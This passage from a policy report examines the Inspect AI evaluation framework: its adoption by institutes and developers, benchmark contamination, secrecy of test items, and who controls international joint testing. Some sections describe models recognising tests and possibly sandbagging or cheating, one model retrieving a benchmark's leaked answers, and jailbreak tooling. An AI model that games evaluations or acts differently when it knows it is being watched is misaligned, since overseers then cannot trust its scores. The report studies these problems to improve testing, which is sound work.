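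METR is also moving to Inspect from Vivaria, the framework it built itself, and recommends Inspect for new projects, according to its *Vivaria* page. METR technical staff member Mischa Spiegelmock told the British institute that Inspect is "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations and that METR has built its own open-source cloud platform on top of it.

The United States is the clearest case of a foreign government using Inspect, because CAISI itself names it as the framework it uses. In the Manifund appeal, Michael Schmatz of the British institute says that CAISI also based its version of the hacking benchmark Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals.

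The evidence on AI developers is patchier. Husain writes that Anthropic, DeepMind and "Grok" (presumably xAI, which makes the Grok models) have adopted Inspect.

- Anthropic built Petri, a tool in which one model probes another for tendencies such as deception, on top of Inspect, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.
- xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes an audit with an internal tool built from Petri 2.0. It doesn't mention Inspect, so this is indirect evidence at best.
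- For DeepMind, Husain's notes are a second-hand source.
- Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of AI companies' safety testing, lists Inspect as part of the set-up for one company's cybersecurity tests.

If developers, auditors and governments use the same evaluation tool, they can settle some disputes more easily. When a company and an institute report different scores for the same model, they can compare their logs, which share a format, and look for the setting that differs. If each used its own private framework, they would first have to understand each other's code.

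There is much less public evidence about Moonshot. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mentions it in its guidance, and large companies have helped with it, but neither fact shows how many firms test their products with it.

### Does it have to be a government?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still ask why taxpayers should fund the tools. EleutherAI's framework was in wide use before Inspect existed, and Stanford University publishes another, called HELM. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs AILuminate, a benchmark of how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. METR and Anthropic gave away their own tools, Vivaria and Petri. Apollo Research praised Inspect's team as quick and competent and trusted it to maintain the software "for at least a few years", but did not choose Inspect for its official status. A charitable foundation could have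 hired the same people.

No foundation had done so, however, and Apollo Research and METR moved to the British tool despite the existing alternatives. Both already had working frameworks and engineers who knew them. The British government paid for a development team and put it inside an organisation that tests the most capable models for hacking and biological risks. That work requires strong sandboxes and very detailed logs, which a project that mainly ranks chatbots could do without. Apollo said it expected Inspect to keep meeting its needs partly because they overlapped with the institute's.

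Another possible advantage is neutrality. A developer may be reluctant to accept a bad score from a rival's software. Anthropic has handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, the non-profit that Allaire founded, so that the tool's results "will be seen as neutral and credible". The British institute has this advantage because it doesn't sell a model. But Anthropic's decision suggests that a non-profit can have it too, and a government is not neutral between countries. Donelan's remarks about British leadership are unlikely to reassure a rival state. The stronger reasons for public backing are the funding and the demands of the institute's own testing.

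Public backing can also crowd out alternatives, because anyone who wanted to build a competitor would have to raise money against a free, government-funded product. METR is "ramping down new feature development" on Vivaria, which is sensible for METR but leaves one fewer independently written framework under active development. When two such frameworks give the same score, a bug is an unlikely explanation, but if everyone uses Inspect, an error in how it counts attempts would appear in everyone's results and look like agreement.

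Publishing a framework seems to have encouraged people to build tools that work with it. UK AISI's list of extensions includes Docent, made by Transluce, for searching and summarising transcripts, and Lunette, made by Fulcrum Research, for understanding and improving agents. Their makers did not have to write a framework first. On balance, gaining such tools looks worth having fewer general frameworks, though it would be worth paying to maintain a second one as a check.

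### How a tool becomes a standard

Apollo Research called Inspect the obvious candidate for a "Schelling point", the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Suppose ten institutes each have their own framework. When one of them writes a new agent test, the other nine must each rewrite it before they can run it. If nine of them use Inspect, only tests sent to or from the tenth need rewriting. Each new adopter therefore gives the remaining institutes more reason to switch, even if their own frameworks are better.

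Apollo accepted a trade-off of this kind. Its old framework prioritized type safety, a way of catching certain programming errors before the code runs, and Inspect did not. Apollo switched to Inspect anyway and encouraged others to consider doing the same, since "the more developers are using the same framework, the more the benefits will compound".

Other choices have the same effect, though no legislature or standards committee has voted on any of this. Companies write extensions for the framework with the most users, and new staff arrive already knowing it. The British institute also requires outsiders to use Inspect for the autonomous-systems evaluations they submit.

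A standard of this kind can be useful in practice even without legal force. A tester in Seoul can run a test written in London without translating it and can read the resulting log. The standard can also make legal duties easier to meet. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible. A developer can show that its evaluations are reproducible more easily with a framework that officials can install themselves than with one that only the developer's staff can run.

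Under the standard, everyone is still free to choose which tests to run and what score is too dangerous, and no regulator has to accept another country's results. It also offers less protection than a formal standard, where national delegates can object to a change before it takes effect. Inspect's maintainers can change a default setting in an afternoon. That speed helped win Apollo over, but an institute that dislikes a change can only try to persuade the maintainers or run its own copy of the code, which the MIT licence allows. If it ran its own copy, it would gradually lose the main benefit of using Inspect, which is that everyone else uses it too.

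## The case for withholding part of them

Even people who want safety institutes to withhold some information seldom object to publishing the software. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should be careful about what they give the rest of the Network, but counts tools such as Inspect among the "no brainers" to share by default. The five main objections to full publication mostly concern the test items and detailed results, and they justify different amounts of secrecy.

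### Test items in the training data

Developers train language models on text from the web, so a model may be trained on any benchmark published there. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways benchmark items can reach a model. A crawler may copy the benchmark's own files, or a teacher may post worked solutions. Somebody may build a training set out of similar questions. A developer may also include the items on purpose to get a higher score, but only this last route is cheating. Filters that remove exact copies can miss paraphrased items.

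Suppose a model can solve half of a benchmark's 100 items without having seen the answers, and it has memorised leaked answers to 30 items picked at random from the 100. It gets those 30 right and solves about 35 of the other 70, so it scores about 65 instead of 50. The leak adds only about 15 points because the model would have solved about half of the memorised items anyway.

A model with a true success rate *p* that has memorised a share *m* of the items will score *m* + (1 − *m*)*p*, which is *m*(1 − *p*) too high. If two models have memorised the same leaked 30% of the items, one that can solve 20% of the test gains 24 points and one that can solve 90% gains 3. Their scores then differ by 49 points, although the true difference is 70.

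An inflated score on a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests makes the model look safer than it is. This is worse than an inflated score on a test of dangerous abilities, which causes a false alarm.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much contamination raises scores by deliberately training a small open model on benchmark items. One copy trained on 15,000 clean examples and averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. Another trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of all six benchmarks, and averaged 53.3%. The contaminated copy still failed 60% of the items from AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, although it had trained on each of them three times.

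*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked test items in four released *base models*, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and a question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted other items from the same benchmark as leaked if the model wrote them out word for word with their reference answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

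When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four models. This correction is too harsh. In the invented case, it would give the model 35, even though the model can solve half the test. Leaving out the leaked items gives 35 out of 70, which is correct. The same method gives ERNIE about 86% on GSM8K, based on the published figures, compared with the original 91%. Either the model was good at arithmetic anyway, or it had also seen the remaining items in a form that exact matching missed. The leak is hard to dispute, but its effect on ERNIE's ranking is much less certain.

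Other studies found less damage. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 released models on original and paraphrased items, and found that contamination raised scores but rarely changed rankings. Its models come from older families such as Llama-2 and Qwen1.5, so it may not show if the problem has worsened recently. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with a public and a private part, ranked 47 model configurations almost identically on both, with a correlation of about 0.97.

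Stable rankings are more useful to someone choosing between chatbots than to a safety institute, which usually wants to know whether a model has crossed an absolute threshold of danger. Adding ten points to every model's score could push several models past that threshold without changing the rankings.

The objection applies to the test items and to full logs, which contain each item and its target, so an institute that keeps its dataset private but publishes a complete log has still published the dataset. The objection does not apply to the software, because memorising Inspect's source code does not make a model better at chemistry.

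### Tuning to a known test

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains how developers can inflate a score in ordinary work without seeing any answers. They run their agent on a public test, keep the changes that raise its score and discard those that lower it. After enough rounds, they have fitted the agent to the test. An evaluator can measure the inflation by writing a second set of equally difficult tasks, keeping it private, and subtracting the score on the private set from the score on the public one. The difference reflects both this tuning and contamination, where test material ends up in a model's training data. In one such comparison of 20 models, some scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions.

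*MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use tools, has 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. Most models did better on the public tasks. OpenAI's models scored 8.4 points higher on average and open-source models 3.8 points higher, while Kimi K2.5 scored slightly lower. If the public tasks were merely easier, all models would probably gain about the same amount. However, the comparison covers few models per company, and the paper treats the gaps as a reason to investigate, not as proof of contamination.

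Evaluators can also change the public tasks slightly and check whether a model's score drops. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* did this with 89 programming tasks from DeepSWE. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the makers of DeepSWE wrote its tasks from scratch to limit contamination. On the altered tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Tuning could explain these drops, although the altered tasks may be somewhat harder.

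The same researchers repeated an audit of Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line and hidden tests check the results. While working on the tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated what looked like hidden scoring rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor did so on one. A judge model counted these cases, and an agent can sometimes guess a rule. For example, one rule concerned the vocal ranges in a four-part chorale, which any harmony textbook would supply. But the original auditors had also edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and the agent still applied the old rule. That is hard to explain as a guess, and it suggests contamination rather than tuning.

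Keeping test questions secret only partly protects against tuning. *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai legal benchmark, cites an audit that found companies testing dozens of private variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and publishing the best. A developer could do the same on a completely secret test. Suppose it submits 20 variants that can each solve half of all such items, and the test has 100 items. If chance affects each score independently, the best of the 20 will score about 59 on average. An institute therefore has to limit attempts as well as hide the questions.

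Developers who have the test items, scoring code or item-by-item results can see exactly what to work on and tune their models to the test. That is a reason to withhold these materials, but not a general framework.

### Questions that teach something dangerous

The Canadian institute set out its idea of "selective disclosure" in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026 by ISED, a Canadian ministry. The paper warns that evaluations of chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks may need detailed questions and answers about making weapons or carrying out attacks. Publishing the answers to such a test would give readers instructions for doing these things.

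Test questions can be sensitive even without the answers. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says the institute tries to match its tests to specific pathways to harm, and that working out those pathways often requires highly sensitive information. A list of 50 questions written by government weapons experts could show a reader which steps the experts think are hardest.

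Detailed results may be even more dangerous. If a tester asks a model without safeguards how to make a toxin and the model answers well, the log contains a recipe that wasn't in the dataset. ISED similarly points out that a full report on successful *jailbreaks*, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, would show the public how to attack the model.

ISED gives no example of anyone using a published test to cause harm, so the objection rests on reasoning about what could happen. That reasoning is weak for most tests. Capture-the-flag puzzles, for example, are teaching material that thousands of students already solve. The reasoning is strong for a small number of biological and chemical items, because nobody can undo the release of a weapon design, whereas an institute whose arithmetic test leaks can write new questions.

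### Tools that draw out a model's abilities

To learn what harm a model could do if misused, testers have to push it as hard as a determined user would. UK AISI says it rewords prompts, adjusts settings, gives the model extra training, breaks its safeguards, and builds *scaffolding*, software around the model that gives it tools and lets it work in several steps. Criminals would want the same methods, and so would rival companies trying to improve their own models. Thurnherr adds that even leaked results could point competitors towards lines of research they had not thought promising.

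This objection also applies to the software. Inspect's agent loop is scaffolding, and Moonshot's attack modules generate prompts meant to get past safeguards. The strength of the objection depends on how much publication adds to what people already have. Inspect's loop adds little, since companies sell coding agents that do the same job. Moonshot's modules automate generic tricks, and developers can run them as easily as attackers can and fix the weaknesses they find. A newly discovered way around a particular model's safeguards is much more useful to an attacker, at least until the developer fixes it.

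The objection therefore supports withholding particular prompts, attack methods and specially trained models, but not the framework, because a tester can keep a sensitive solver in a private package and run it on the public version of Inspect.

Withholding has a drawback here too. An institute that has Inspect but none of this know-how may get a low score from a dangerous model and conclude that the model is safe. Even UK AISI says it has "a long way to go" before it can claim to draw out a model's full abilities.

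### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell when they are being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. This becomes a problem when it changes how the model behaves. The model may behave unusually well, behave badly because nothing in the simulation has real consequences, deliberately do poorly, or look for a way to cheat. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes unprompted awareness, which is how often a model mentions without being asked that it may be in a test, from prompted awareness, which is how well it can tell tests from real use when a tester asks.

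*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use when prompted to. Twelve models classified 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, by answering up to five either-or questions about each. The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

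Li and colleagues regard these figures as an upper bound, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one unasked. The figures also depend on the sample of real conversations, which came from public sources and may differ from those a company receives. The study did not measure whether models act on the knowledge that they are being tested.

Li and colleagues did not compare published tests with private ones, so their results cannot show whether publication makes tests easier to recognise. In at least one case, it clearly did. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, while working on a question from BrowseComp, a published test of web research, worked out which benchmark it was facing and retrieved the answers from public files. The makers had encrypted the answers, but the key was also public. Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions in one configuration,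 removed the leaks and reran those problems. The model still solved eight of them, and the total score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Keeping tests private removes this route, but models can still recognize tests in other ways. The British case study notes that some suspicion may be unavoidable, because many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes jobs that nobody yet gives to models. A request to run a nuclear plant, for example, is implausible whether or not the test is online. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that, across 37 open models, awareness of being tested also depended on training. It depended mainly on whether developers had trained a model to follow instructions, and much less on the model's size.

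A shared framework could conceivably give models another clue that they are being tested. If thousands of published transcripts contain Inspect's default instructions, models may come to associate that wording with tests. This is speculation, but testers can easily guard against it by rewriting the defaults. They can also check whether models recognize a test by using EvalDetectBench, public software that works with any evaluation written for Inspect, including a private one.

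### Private tests on public software

The obvious compromise is to publish the framework and keep the test items secret. NitiBench+ has three parts: a published set for developers, a test set that its makers will never publish, and a reserve of 672 items to replace the test set if it leaks. Across the first 13 models tested, scores on the published and secret sets differed by at most 0.16 points. If a later model does far better on the published set, that would suggest it may have been trained on those items.

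Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 shows why a held-back set is useful even when nobody intends to cheat. Anthropic first reported that it had trained the model only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, then corrected this to say that the training data had also included the public test puzzles. It replaced the public scores in its chart with scores from a "semi-private" set on which it had not trained. Without that set, the mistake would have left no usable ARC-AGI-1 result.

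Test questions are hard to keep private when the model is closed, because an institute has to send them to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. UK AISI therefore wants guarantees that companies will not log its tests, and it is trying to settle how much it can tell them without revealing its full method. An institute can avoid the problem with an open-weight model by running it on its own hardware. NIST has developers submit their software for its face recognition tests, so they never see the images, but an AI company will be more reluctant to hand over its most valuable model.

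Keeping a test secret does not ensure that it is a good one. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated a market of developers, benchmarks and customers, and compared published scores with how well the models met customers' needs. Making the benchmarks private narrowed the gap much more for some benchmarks than for others. This is only a simulation, but the result makes sense because hiding a test's questions does not make them more relevant.

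### Different readers, different details

ISED wants openness by default, but with different levels of detail for three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as other institutes can receive more under controls, and the model's developer may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. When a dataset is too dangerous to publish, ISED would have evaluators describe how they built and checked it, perhaps with made-up examples.

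ISED calls it an open question how much of an ordinary test set should stay secret. But it thinks evaluators must withhold a large proportion to reduce contamination substantially, because a developer can use the published items to generate similar ones for training.

Thurnherr considers the narrower question of what Britain and the United States should share with the other members of the Network. For each kind of information, she asks whether it contains company secrets and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security.

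| Thurnherr's category | What she puts in it | Her reasons |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers", to share by default | Evaluation software; standards for evaluation and risk management; definitions of AI incidents; lessons from running an institute | Little risk from a leak; other institutes can do more |
| "Gray area", to decide case by case | Detailed evaluation methods; unfinished research; risk forecasts; results for models already released | Useful to other institutes, but a leak could help misuse or annoy developers |
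| "High trust", to withhold by default | Access to unreleased models and their test results; company secrets; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | A leak could help rivals or end companies' cooperation |

Thurnherr admits that her categories are broad. "Detailed evaluation methods" covers both the flag hunt and a procedure for getting weapons advice out of a model. No single rule suits both, so it makes more sense to decide test by test. Her point about companies is harder to answer. An institute without legal powers tests unreleased models because developers let it, and they may stop if their secrets reach nine other governments, so the institute has to keep some information secret to keep its access.

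Vetted access would let more people use sensitive material without making it public. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of model access for outside evaluators, from asking questions and reading the answers to full access to a model's internal workings. They think companies can probably manage the security risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms.

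Their proposal concerns models, but an institute could protect test items in the same way. A researcher in Nairobi might run a private British test through a controlled service and receive the scores without downloading the questions. The service would cost money and take staff time, and someone would have to decide who is trustworthy enough to use it.

### What secrecy costs

On 23 July 2026 the British and American institutes published a joint study, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Chinese model scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The American models were unnamed, so outsiders who doubt the comparison can't repeat it.

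The finding may well be right. But outsiders can catch mistakes as well as bias only in material they can see. The Americans were able to find and fix bugs in AgentDojo because researchers in Zurich had published it. Only the institute's own staff can find an error in a private test's answer key, and they have the least reason to look for one.

A government without access to the withheld test items can only accept the result on trust or run a public test whose items the model may have memorised. Institutes could publish retired items so that others can judge the quality of past tests, but they cannot publish the most dangerous items, and the most important results depend on those. A second institute could rerun such a test in confidence, but its agreement will persuade a sceptical government only if that government trusts the second institute more than the first. A joint study by two close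 allies therefore does little to persuade it.

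## The case that shared tools leave control with a few

In July 2025, nine members of the Network tested whether AI agents would help with fraud or leak private information. Kenya's institute wrote ten of the tasks, and Singapore's institute ran them on Moonshot and wrote the guides for judging the results. Kenya could have installed Moonshot immediately because it is free, but some researchers argue that this would not have given Kenya the power to test models alone. They argue that free tools can spread around the world while a few institutes and companies keep control of the testing.

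### Two kinds of authority

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) make this argument in the most detail in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* They define *design authority* as control over what a test measures and how evaluators score it, and *infrastructure authority* as control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. They also distinguish setting a test's rules from contributing tasks or languages to it, since a contributor, as Kenya was in July, has much less say.

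Their demanding standard for independence requires an evaluator to choose its own methods and publish its findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure supplier. The evaluator must also be able to keep running and repeating its tests over time. Installing Inspect makes some of this easier but does not guarantee any of it.

Adan and colleagues sort evaluations into four types, according to who holds each kind of authority:

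- *Extractive collaboration*: outsiders control the infrastructure and most of the design, while the local team supplies data, labour or a few tasks.
- *Dependent innovation*: the local team designs the test but needs somebody else's resources to run it.
- *Constrained independence*: the local team designs the test and controls at least some of the resources, but lacks the means to expand or continue.
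- *Execution without design*: an institute runs tests that others designed.

### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues selected 12 African evaluation projects, dated between November 2022 and December 2025, from more than 200 sources. Three researchers separately classified each project using public documents, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

Only two teams earned a "high" rating for independence. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, studied how much recorded speech a speech-recognition system needs. The work took about 20 hours of processor time, paid for by a Hewlett Foundation grant. South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of over 115,000 tweets labelled by sentiment, without outside funding, using their own computers and some paid cloud services.

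Masakhane, an African research community, got a "partial" rating for each of its three benchmarks. It designed the benchmarks itself, and one covers 64 African languages, but it depended on free credits and short-term grants to run them. One benchmark needed five sources of support. Another, Uhura, tested OpenAI's models with free credits from OpenAI, and several of Uhura's co-authors worked at the company.

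Hospitals in five African countries collected ultrasound scans from 120 patients for a study, but researchers in Barcelona did all the computing and analysis. The researchers needed only one consumer-grade graphics card, so expensive hardware didn't keep the African hospitals out of the analysis. Adan and colleagues blame a lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority.

No team that held design authority without full infrastructure authority was rated above "partial". Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The ratings also depend on a debatable rule that counts a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource but a company's free credits as only partial control, because the company can withdraw them. Lelapa AI, a South African company using free Microsoft credits,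 was therefore rated "partial" while Sunbird was rated "high", although both kinds of support run out. The rule is reasonable, but without it SAfriSenti might be the only project rated "high".

A more serious limitation is that both highly rated teams worked with models they had trained or adapted themselves, so neither needed a leading AI company's permission. Their success is little evidence of whether Uganda could independently test OpenAI's newest model. Uhura did test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but its researchers could see only the inputs and outputs. None of the 12 projects documents access to an unreleased model or to the internal workings of a closed one, so they could produce evidence about commercial models only after release.

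### Who ran the models in the joint exercises

If African poverty alone caused these patterns, the Network's richer members should not show them. To check this, Adan and colleagues recorded each institute's role in the three joint testing exercises published by October 2026. Ten members and three exercises gave 29 records, since the United States was absent from the last exercise. Seven records are almost empty because the report on the first exercise names only its three leaders.

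| Member | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United States | Led, ran models | Gave input | Absent |
| Japan | Role unknown | Co-led, ran models | Translated, annotated, analysed |
| Australia | Role unknown | Ran its own tests | Ran its own tests |
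| France | Role unknown | Supplied a cyber benchmark, annotated | Added tasks, ran its own tests |
| South Korea | Role unknown | Translated, annotated, analysed | Ran its own variations |
| European Union | Role unknown | Gave input | Ran cyber tests |
| Canada | Role unknown | Translated, annotated, analysed | Translated, annotated, analysed |
| Kenya | Role unknown | Annotated, analysed | Wrote tasks, annotated, analysed |

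Every institute that led an exercise, or part of one, also ran models in it. Between February and July, Kenya's role grew from checking and analysing answers in Swahili to writing tasks about phishing, impersonation and other fraud, and the simulated tools an agent could use. The fraud part had 79 tasks, according to the dataset list in Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *International Joint Testing Exercise*, and Kenya wrote about one in eight of them. Four institutes that were not leading contributed substantially to the design in July, and Kenya is the only one of them with no recorded model runs.

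Canada has no recorded runs either. It translated and analysed Farsi in both 2025 exercises and Cantonese in the first, and it helped examine the cybersecurity results. Canada is rich, so national income cannot fully explain which countries run the models. Adan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how joint testing divides the work.

That division could have a more innocent explanation. Seah and colleagues write that the July exercise was mainly about testing methods, so a single institute may have run the main tests to keep the conditions the same. The Network also let Australia, France, South Korea and the European Union run models in July, although none of them led any part of the exercise.

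Adan and colleagues caution that they relied on published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Some roles may have gone undocumented, and Canada or Kenya may have chosen to specialise in languages. Japan ran its own tests in February and has no recorded runs in July, but it is unlikely to have lost the ability in five months. Kenya's lack of recorded runs therefore does not prove that it was unable to run the models. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants, which could settle the question.

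### What a copy of the code leaves out

One reply is that anyone may copy and change open code. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform* reports that Ian Hogarth invited others to "help adapt and build upon" Inspect at its launch. Kenya doesn't need Singapore's permission to install Moonshot, write different scoring rules and publish its own results.

This reply works well for the July fraud test. Testing two models on Kenya's ten tasks in nine languages takes 180 runs. A laptop and an API key would probably be enough, and the bill would be small. In the February exercise, Singapore tested two open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware could have downloaded and retested.

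More demanding tests can require more than code and expertise. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, had the code and plenty of expertise. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes the laboratory's tests of 18 models, including American and Chinese ones. The laboratory used Inspect for two general agent benchmarks, GAIA and USACO, with the same ReAct agent as the flag hunt. It ran most of the open-weight models on eight A100 processors, but sent requests for DeepSeek's models and the largest Llama model to outside companies.

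Memory limits would explain this. Even at one byte per parameter, DeepSeek's 685 billion parameters take up 685 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes on eight of the larger A100s. An institute that can't fit a model on its own machines has to send its test items to whoever hosts the model, and the host can change the service or end it.

The laboratory could not have hosted the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google however much hardware it had, so it tested them through the companies' APIs, as any paying customer can. A small country also has little to offer a developer in return for access to an unreleased model.

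An institute's staff are also hard to replicate. The UK AI Security Institute spent two years building the systems in its Engineering Playbook, and a country that copies them still needs engineers to maintain them. Kenya's institute seems better placed on staffing than most African projects. According to Adan and colleagues, it has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no dedicated computing power on the public record.

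### Whether joint work builds skill

A second reply is that institutes learn by taking part. The records support this more strongly than Adan and colleagues' conclusions suggest. France, South Korea and the European Union had no recorded model runs in February, but all three ran models in July. Over the same five months, Kenya went from annotating answers to writing tasks.

These gains were unequal, however. France, South Korea and the European Union could presumably pay for their own computing power, but practice in writing tasks doesn't give Kenya the money to run them. There is also no way yet to tell whether Kenya would have taken the next step, because Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise.

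### Platforms outside the Network

China has its own open-source evaluation framework, OpenCompass, published by Shanghai AI Laboratory. Outside observers often describe the laboratory as state-backed, while *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls it a nonprofit, and it could be both. The framework (Cao, Chen and colleagues, *OpenCompass*, 2026) supports more than 100 datasets and splits large runs into small jobs that many processors can do at once. It has built-in support for Chinese cloud services, including Alibaba's.

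OpenCompass mostly does general testing of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Cao and colleagues list safety among the areas it covers, but they describe no safety benchmarks. American companies also use many of its tests, such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The leaderboard in the paper suggests that the platform was not built to favor Chinese models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first with an average of 81.3, ahead of the Chinese company Zhipu's GLM-5 with 79.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5 with 78.8.

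The laboratory has since released DeepSafe, which competes more directly with Inspect on safety. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents the tool, which brings together over 20 safety benchmarks and includes a judge model trained on 87,000 safety examples. A companion tool, DeepScan, examines a model's internal workings and so requires its weights. Zhang and colleagues mention both Inspect and OpenCompass, and say they built something new because existing frameworks measure a model's behaviour without explaining what causes it. Political reasons may also have played a part, but a technical paper would be unlikely to mention them.

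Other Chinese organisations are building their own tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences that covers severe risks. Concordia AI, a social enterprise, runs a platform that tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers worldwide. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* calls it the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

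China has alternatives to the Western tools, but they do not yet amount to a separate system. Shanghai AI Laboratory used British software in 2025 even though it had its own framework. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in an update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested 13 American and Chinese models and took their hacking puzzles from Cybench, the benchmark that CAISI also adapted. Code and public test items evidently cross political lines, but private test items and access to unreleased models probably do so much less easily, because governments and companies have to agree to share them.

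India is not a member of the Network, but the Network tested Telugu in both 2025 exercises and Hindi in July, relying on staff at the member institutes who knew these languages. An Indian laboratory can install Moonshot, Inspect or OpenCompass as freely as anyone else, but no Indian institute had a formal role in deciding what counted as a safe answer in Hindi.

### One tool or several

OpenCompass and DeepSafe could provide the independent check that a single shared framework lacks, even if they may seem to duplicate work wastefully. A second framework helps more if its errors are unrelated to those of the first.

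Suppose each of two frameworks gives a badly wrong result on one test in 50, and their errors are unrelated. If every country uses the same framework, 2% of the results are wrong and nobody's results disagree. If somebody reruns every test on the other framework, both are wrong on only one test in 2,500. Exactly one is wrong on nearly 4% of tests, and evaluators can find those tests by looking for results that disagree.

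In practice, the frameworks will share some errors. If GPQA's answer key contains a mistake, Inspect and OpenCompass will both mark the correct answer wrong. Suppose half of the errors come from the test items and half from the software. Then about 1% of results will be wrong on both frameworks, and adding the second framework will have removed only half of the errors. Evaluators would need separately written test items to remove most of the rest.

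Having several frameworks also helps only if people run the same test on more than one. Shanghai AI Laboratory used OpenCompass and Inspect in the same study, but for different benchmarks, so neither set of results could be used to check the other.

Having several tools could also help politically. A government that distrusts Britain may accept a result from a tool that somebody else maintains, and maintainers have more reason to listen to users who can switch to another tool. Since rewriting tests takes a lot of work, it would make sense to repeat a test on a second framework when a government is about to restrict a model based on the result, but not for routine tests.

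None of this would help Kenya much. Having three free frameworks instead of one doesn't give a country more computing power, and the same companies still decide whether it can test their unreleased models.

### What the critics ask for

Adan and colleagues don't want joint testing to stop. They want participants to have more control over it, and they set five conditions that anyone can check against the published record of an exercise:

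- Every participant leads at least one category of harm or family of tasks, including its metrics and scoring.
- Every participant gets model access and computing power directly, rather than only through the leader's platform.
- The terms of access are in writing, say how renewal works and last for several years.
- The tasks reflect risks in the participants' own countries, and someone checks the judge models in each language.
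- Participants may publish separately and keep using the datasets and tools they helped to build.

They judged that Kenya's part in the July exercise failed the condition on direct access and partly met the conditions on leadership, local risks and publication. The public record doesn't show whether Kenya had lasting terms of access.

They also ask governments and international bodies to pay for permanent testing capacity in Africa, with dedicated computing power and multi-year funding. This would give researchers steadier support than the company credits and research grants available to the 12 projects, which run out and force researchers to apply again. None of the commercial programmes publishes its rules on what researchers may publish, so a team can't easily tell whether it would lose access over an unwelcome result.

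Some of these conditions would be hard to meet. If all nine participants had led a strand in July, the exercise would have needed nine strands rather than two, and nine sets of scoring rules would have made the results harder to compare. Members could instead take turns leading over several exercises. Direct access to a released model is easy to arrange and may require only an API budget, but Britain and Singapore cannot promise access to an unreleased model that belongs to a private company.

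The right to reuse the tests would cost little. The institutes could agree in writing that each participant may keep a private copy of the tasks and tools and rerun them, provided it doesn't publish them where models might train on the answers. Kenya could then repeat the fraud test on newer models whenever it could pay for the API calls.

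## Do the same tools give comparable results in different countries?

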